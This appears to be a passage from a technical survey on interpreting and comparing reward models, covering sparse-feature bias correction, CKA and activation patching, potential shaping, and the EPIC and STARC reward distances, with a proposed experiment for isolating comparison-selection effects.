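Newer methods use sparse features to correct a reward model without collecting different comparisons. *SteerRM* (2026) starts with pairs of answers that differ in format or style. It finds the features that respond to this difference and suppresses them whenever the reward model scores an answer. Unlike SARM, it needs no retraining.

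*BiasReducer* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the activations of the chosen and rejected answers. A chosen answer may be both longer and more confident than the rejected one, and the autoencoder won't necessarily represent length and confidence with separate features. The method therefore adds training terms that assign particular features to length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence.

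*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies a small classifier to sparse features from the twelfth layer to detect unstable preferences, and compares it with an identical classifier that reads the raw activations. Such comparisons matter for all these methods because a feature that people can name doesn't necessarily predict better than the activations it came from.

### Reward models trained on differently selected comparisons

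None of these studies compares the internal representations of reward models trained on comparisons selected by different rules, and a search of arXiv found no study that does.

Some selection experiments couldn't reveal such a difference. Zhao and Jun trained only the final weights, so every rule they tested left the reward model's activations the same and could change only how the model combined them into a score.

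The preference-shift study comes closest, because its reward models learned from different datasets. Le and colleagues used CKA to compare each model with the original language model, not with models trained on other comparisons. But they did find that a reward model trained on correct labels from a different dataset was on average 5.22 percentage points less accurate than one trained on correct labels from the dataset used in the test. Replacing the correct labels with the small model's labels lowered accuracy under ordinary training by only another 1.15 points.

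The source of the comparisons therefore mattered more than label quality, but the datasets differ in much more than the choice of pairs. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The prompts and instructions to raters also differ, and the UltraFeedback labels come from an AI model. To isolate the effect of selection, researchers would have to train reward models from the same starting point on the same number of pairs, chosen from one pool by different rules. They would also need several runs per rule, because two networks trained on the same pairs can end up with different activations.

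## When do representations reveal what a reward model rewards?

Even a well-controlled experiment could mislead if it compared only activations. CKA compares the final activations h and leaves out the weights w, but a robot or chatbot trains on the reward r = w·h, which depends on both.

### Same activations, opposite rewards

For the four answers in the CKA example, the topic activation is 3 or −3, depending on the topic, and the accuracy activation is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table shows an original reward model with weights (1, 2) and two variants. The reversed model has the same activations but weights of (−1, −2). In the stretched model, the accuracy activation is ten times as large and its weight is a tenth as large, so the weights are (1, 0.2).

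| Answer | Original activations | Original reward | Reversed reward | Stretched activations | Stretched reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1, right | (3, 1) | 5 | −5 | (3, 10) | 5 |
| Topic 1, wrong | (3, −1) | 1 | −1 | (3, −10) | 1 |
| Topic 2, right | (−3, 1) | −1 | 1 | (−3, 10) | −1 |
| Topic 2, wrong | (−3, −1) | −5 | 5 | (−3, −10) | −5 |

The original and reversed models have a CKA of 1 because their activations are identical. But they rank every pair of answers in opposite orders, so a chatbot trained on the reversed model would learn to give wrong answers.

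The original and stretched models give every answer the same reward, yet their CKA is low:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{36^2+40^2}{\sqrt{36^2+4^2}\;\sqrt{36^2+400^2}}\approx 0.20$$

More generally, for any invertible matrix S, replacing h with Sh and w with (S⁻¹)ᵀw leaves every reward unchanged. Rotations and uniform rescaling don't change CKA, but uneven stretching can lower it. Comparing the scores directly avoids both errors, since their correlation is −1 for the reversed model and 1 for the stretched one.

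### Information that doesn't reach the score

If the original model has weights of (1, 0), its reward depends only on the topic, but a probe with weights (0, 1) can still read accuracy perfectly from the activations. More generally, a change in h doesn't affect the score if it is at right angles to w. A model with 4,096 final activations therefore has 4,095 independent directions for information that a probe can find but the score doesn't use. So a successful probe shows what a reward model could reward with different weights.

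At the final layer, researchers can check whether the score uses a direction by multiplying that direction by w. Earlier activations pass through more layers before the model computes the score, so researchers have to change those activations and measure the effect on the reward.

One method is activation patching. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, the researcher runs a network on a clean input and a corrupted one, copies an internal state from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measures how far the output recovers. For a reward model, the recovered share is

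$$\frac{r_{\text{patched}}-r_{\text{corrupted}}}{r_{\text{clean}}-r_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives a correct answer to a sum a reward of 2, and the same answer with one wrong digit a reward of 0. If copying one component's activations from the correct answer's run into the wrong answer's run raises the reward to 1.5, that component carries enough information to restore 75% of the gap. The result is easiest to interpret when the two inputs differ in one controlled way. Researchers should also check that copying unrelated activations doesn't have the same effect.

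*reward-lens* compares patching with a simpler calculation. Each component of a language model adds its output to a running total, and h is the final total, so multiplying each output by w splits the score exactly into contributions from the components. These contributions did not reliably predict the effect of swapping a component's activations between the preferred and rejected answers. Across 64 components in each reward model, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

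For one pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, a component in Skywork's last layer contributed the most, 5.6, but swapping the late components had almost no effect on the reward. Swapping one in the first layer changed the reward by 30.3. According to the paper, other components can make up for a missing late one, while everything later depends on the first layers.

This test used only one pair each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, and the two answers in a preference pair usually differ in many ways. Across 200 helpfulness pairs, the average gap in Skywork's reward was 6.4. A change of 30 therefore suggests that the swap created a state unlike that of either answer, rather than transferring whatever made one of them better.

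### When an edit is too strong or too simple

Researchers can also add a concept's direction to the activations and measure how the reward changes. In the Skywork reward model, *reward-lens* found that each added unit of "confidence" raised the reward by 0.77, and each unit of "hedging" by 0.71. These concepts are close to opposites, so the two directions probably have something else in common that raises the reward.

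For all six concepts tested, the increase was also about 2.9 times the cosine between the concept's direction and w. This is expected for an edit close to the final layer, because adding αv to h changes the score by α(w·v), whatever v represents. The effect of such an edit can therefore be calculated from α, w and v without running an experiment.

Adding the directions for confidence, verbosity and agreement raised Skywork's reward, but in controlled pairs of texts, Skywork gave lower scores to the more confident, longer or more sycophantic version of an answer. This is weak evidence of what Skywork rewards, because there were only two or three pairs for each property. Still, controlled texts test more directly how a model scores real answers, because the model computes their activations from the text itself.

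The size of an edit also affects what it can show. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested edits in two ordinary language models. A conventional steering vector, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, changed the answers, but it had almost no effect when scaled to the size of the natural change in activations. This is a reason to keep edits to a reward model's activations within the range found between real answers. Shi and colleagues' test, which made a safety feature five times as strong, shows that the reward can respond to the feature, but not how much it normally does.

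*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) edits sparse features in a reward model that scores each step of a mathematical solution. In one problem, a step that mistook a triangle's area for its perimeter scored 0.813 before the edit and 0.618 after it, and the system then chose the path to the correct answer instead. The edit lowered scores in general, but it lowered those of flawed steps the most, so the drop in one wrong step's score is less informative than the change relative to correct alternatives.

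### Different rewards, same best behaviour

Knowing exactly what a reward depends on still doesn't settle how an agent will behave. Take the agent that gets −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, and add 1 for every step towards the goal and −1 for every step away. Steps towards the goal now earn 0, and steps away earn −2. If the agent starts two steps from the goal, its returns are:

| Route | Original return | New return |
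|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | −2 | 0 |
| One step away, then three towards | −4 | −2 |

The new reward looks quite different, but both routes gain 2, so the shortest one is still best. (The new rewards are the advantages from the earlier example.) The general form of this change, with optional rescaling by a positive number λ, is

$$R'(s,a,s')=\lambda R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where the agent moves from situation s to s′, γ discounts later rewards, and Φ assigns a number to each situation. Here Φ is minus the distance to the goal, and λ and γ are both 1. Over a complete episode, the added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting situation, which the agent can't change. Researchers call this potential shaping. It preserves the best behaviour even if the environment's rules change.

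If a chatbot's answer counts as a complete episode, shaping amounts to adding a number that depends only on the prompt. The topic activation in the table above does this if the prompt determines the topic. It contributes 3 to the score of a right answer about topic 1, while accuracy contributes 2. Topic would therefore appear to be the main reason for that score, although it can't affect which answer to the prompt scores higher. Explaining the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem.

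In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) use this freedom to make a reward easier to inspect. They search for the potential Φ that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible, then plot the result. One measure of simplicity is the average size of the rewards, which favours rewards close to 0 almost everywhere. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. The method needs only the reward model's outputs, so it works for any kind of network.

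In a 10-by-10 grid world, Jenner and Gleave started with a reward of 1 at a goal square and disguised it with several kinds of shaping, including random potentials. Their method recovered something close to the original reward. But rewards learned from simulated preferences still looked noisy after applying the method. Shaping alone couldn't explain this noise, so the reward model had probably made real errors.

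The method worked better on mountain car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. It made the learned rewards clearly simpler, especially when the simulated preferences also rewarded progress, as human preferences often do. However, the plots covered only expert driving. Jenner and Gleave also warn that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version.

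### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, compare rewards without training an agent. Their measure, EPIC, first removes any shaping by replacing each reward with

$$R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where A, S and S′ are random actions and situations. If shaping adds to the reward for reaching s′, it lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by a matching amount, and the two effects cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

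To detect a difference between two rewards, the sample of moves used to compare them has to include the places where they differ. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze with a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward under three samples, and the true return of new agents trained on each reward.

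| Reward | Random moves | Expert's moves | Mixture | New agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from simulated preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks almost perfect when judged only on the expert's moves, but it produces the worst agent. A mixture of expert and random moves reveals the problem because the expert gets around the wall and the random moves stray from the direct route.

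Gleave and colleagues also prove that an agent trained to perfection on one reward can lose at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert}{1-\gamma}\times\text{distance}$$

of the other reward R. Here ‖R‖ measures the typical size of R. K is large if the best agents often make moves that are rare in the sample. The limit can be too loose to help. Suppose all rewards are 1 or −1, γ is 0.99, K is 10 and the distance is 0.05. The limit is then 800, although no two agents' returns can differ by more than 200.

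Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show in *STARC* that EPIC's limit on loss depends on the overall size of the rewards, including rewards for moves that can't happen. If the possible returns cover only a narrow range, an agent can lose most of that range despite a small EPIC distance. STARC distances take the environment's rules into account. The paper proves that, in environments with finitely many situations and actions, a small STARC distance guarantees a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC.

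STARC is harder to estimate well. In Reacher, a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and an equivalent one, although the correct distance is 0. They estimated 1.71 for the opposite reward, so the distances still ranked the rewards correctly. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that the best STARC versions are also slower to compute than EPIC, because they require an estimate of future reward from each situation.

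With human raters, researchers have no true reward to measure a learned reward against. They can still measure how far apart several learned rewards are, but close agreement is weak evidence that the rewards are right if they were all learned from similar comparisons.

### What checks on outputs can miss

The most common check on a reward model is how often it predicts the winner in new pairs. This check can fail in two ways. In the vase example, three sets of weights gave the same prediction for every available pair but led to very different behaviour. Two rewards can also lead to the same behaviour but give different predictions, as the original and shaped rewards above do when a rater compares two steps towards the goal with two steps away from it.

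The choice of test pairs matters too. Le and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar preference data did not carry over to other datasets. They also had reward models pick the best of four answers. Models trained with ANCHOR, their method with the better pairwise accuracy, picked the top answer 2.2 percentage points more often than models trained the ordinary way. This is a mild test, because a chatbot in training can search far more widely for high-scoring answers.

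Plots of learned against true reward have a similar weakness. *B-Pref* plotted both rewards over time in four simulated tasks, using only behaviour from agents trained on the learned reward. The curves matched reasonably well apart from their scale. But such a plot can't show errors in the learned reward for situations the agent never comes near. In the vase example, the curves for all three sets of weights would rise and fall together on the clips raters had seen. Adding behaviour from untrained, half-trained and differently trained agents would make the plots a stronger test.

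Training a new agent on the frozen reward tests more of the reward, because the agent has to learn from scratch. In the maze, agents trained alongside rewards that were learned from demonstrations scored between −5.1 and −5.4, but new agents trained on the frozen rewards scored around −29. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward works only for the agent trained alongside it, the method has learned a way to train that agent, not really a reward function.

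Checking a reward model by training new agents on it takes a lot of computation, and a bad result could come from the learning algorithm instead of the reward. A good result can also hide errors. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks A first, then C, then B. An agent that can reach A will choose it, so the error won't show. If A becomes unavailable, the agent will choose C, the option the user likes least. Researchers therefore need to test new agents in changed environments too, and after different lengths of training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw one repaired reward fail under much longer training, and they suggest training new agents for about as long as the repair took.

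### An experiment that isolates selection

In the *B-Pref* comparison of selection rules, every agent filled its own pool of clips. A rule that improved the agent early on also gave itself better clips to choose from later. To separate the choice of pairs from everything else, an experiment could work as follows:

1. Record one large pool of varied clips, and don't add to it.
2. Fix the teacher's answer to each pair in advance, so that every rule gets the same answer if it picks the same pair.
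3. For each seed, create one set of starting weights and one small set of initial answers, and give copies to all the rules.
4. Let each rule choose the same number of further pairs, with random choice as one of the rules. Train every reward model for the same number of steps.
5. Repeat this with at least ten seeds.
6. Test all the reward models on the same new pairs, measure the distances between their rewards, and train several new agents on each.

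Comparing rules by CKA in language models requires all the layers to be trainable, because CKA will be 1 for every pair of rules if only the final weights change. Researchers could then add probes, controlled pairs of answers, and edits of natural size to test whether a difference in the activations affects the reward.

Differences between reward models trained with different rules are hard to interpret without knowing how much models trained with the same rule differ. Suppose two models trained with the same rule but different seeds are 0.10 apart on average. If models trained with different rules are 0.11 apart, the rule has probably made little difference, while a distance of 0.20 would suggest a real effect. Both averages should include only pairs of models with different seeds, because shared starting weights can also make two models alike.

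To check whether the gap could be due to chance, researchers can swap the two rules' labels within some of the seeds and recalculate the gap. With five seeds, there are only 16 distinct ways to do this, so even a perfect separation has a p-value of about 0.06. With ten seeds, there are 512 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002.

The same design could work with a real person. A pool of 100 clips contains 4,950 pairs. At 4 seconds per answer, about the average in the 2017 system, one person could judge them all in five and a half hours, spread over several sessions. Every rule could then use the same human answers, including the mistakes and ties.

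In practice, the pairs shown to raters also influence what the agent does next, but a fixed pool leaves out this effect of selection. Repeating the runs with each agent filling its own pool would show how much the effect adds.
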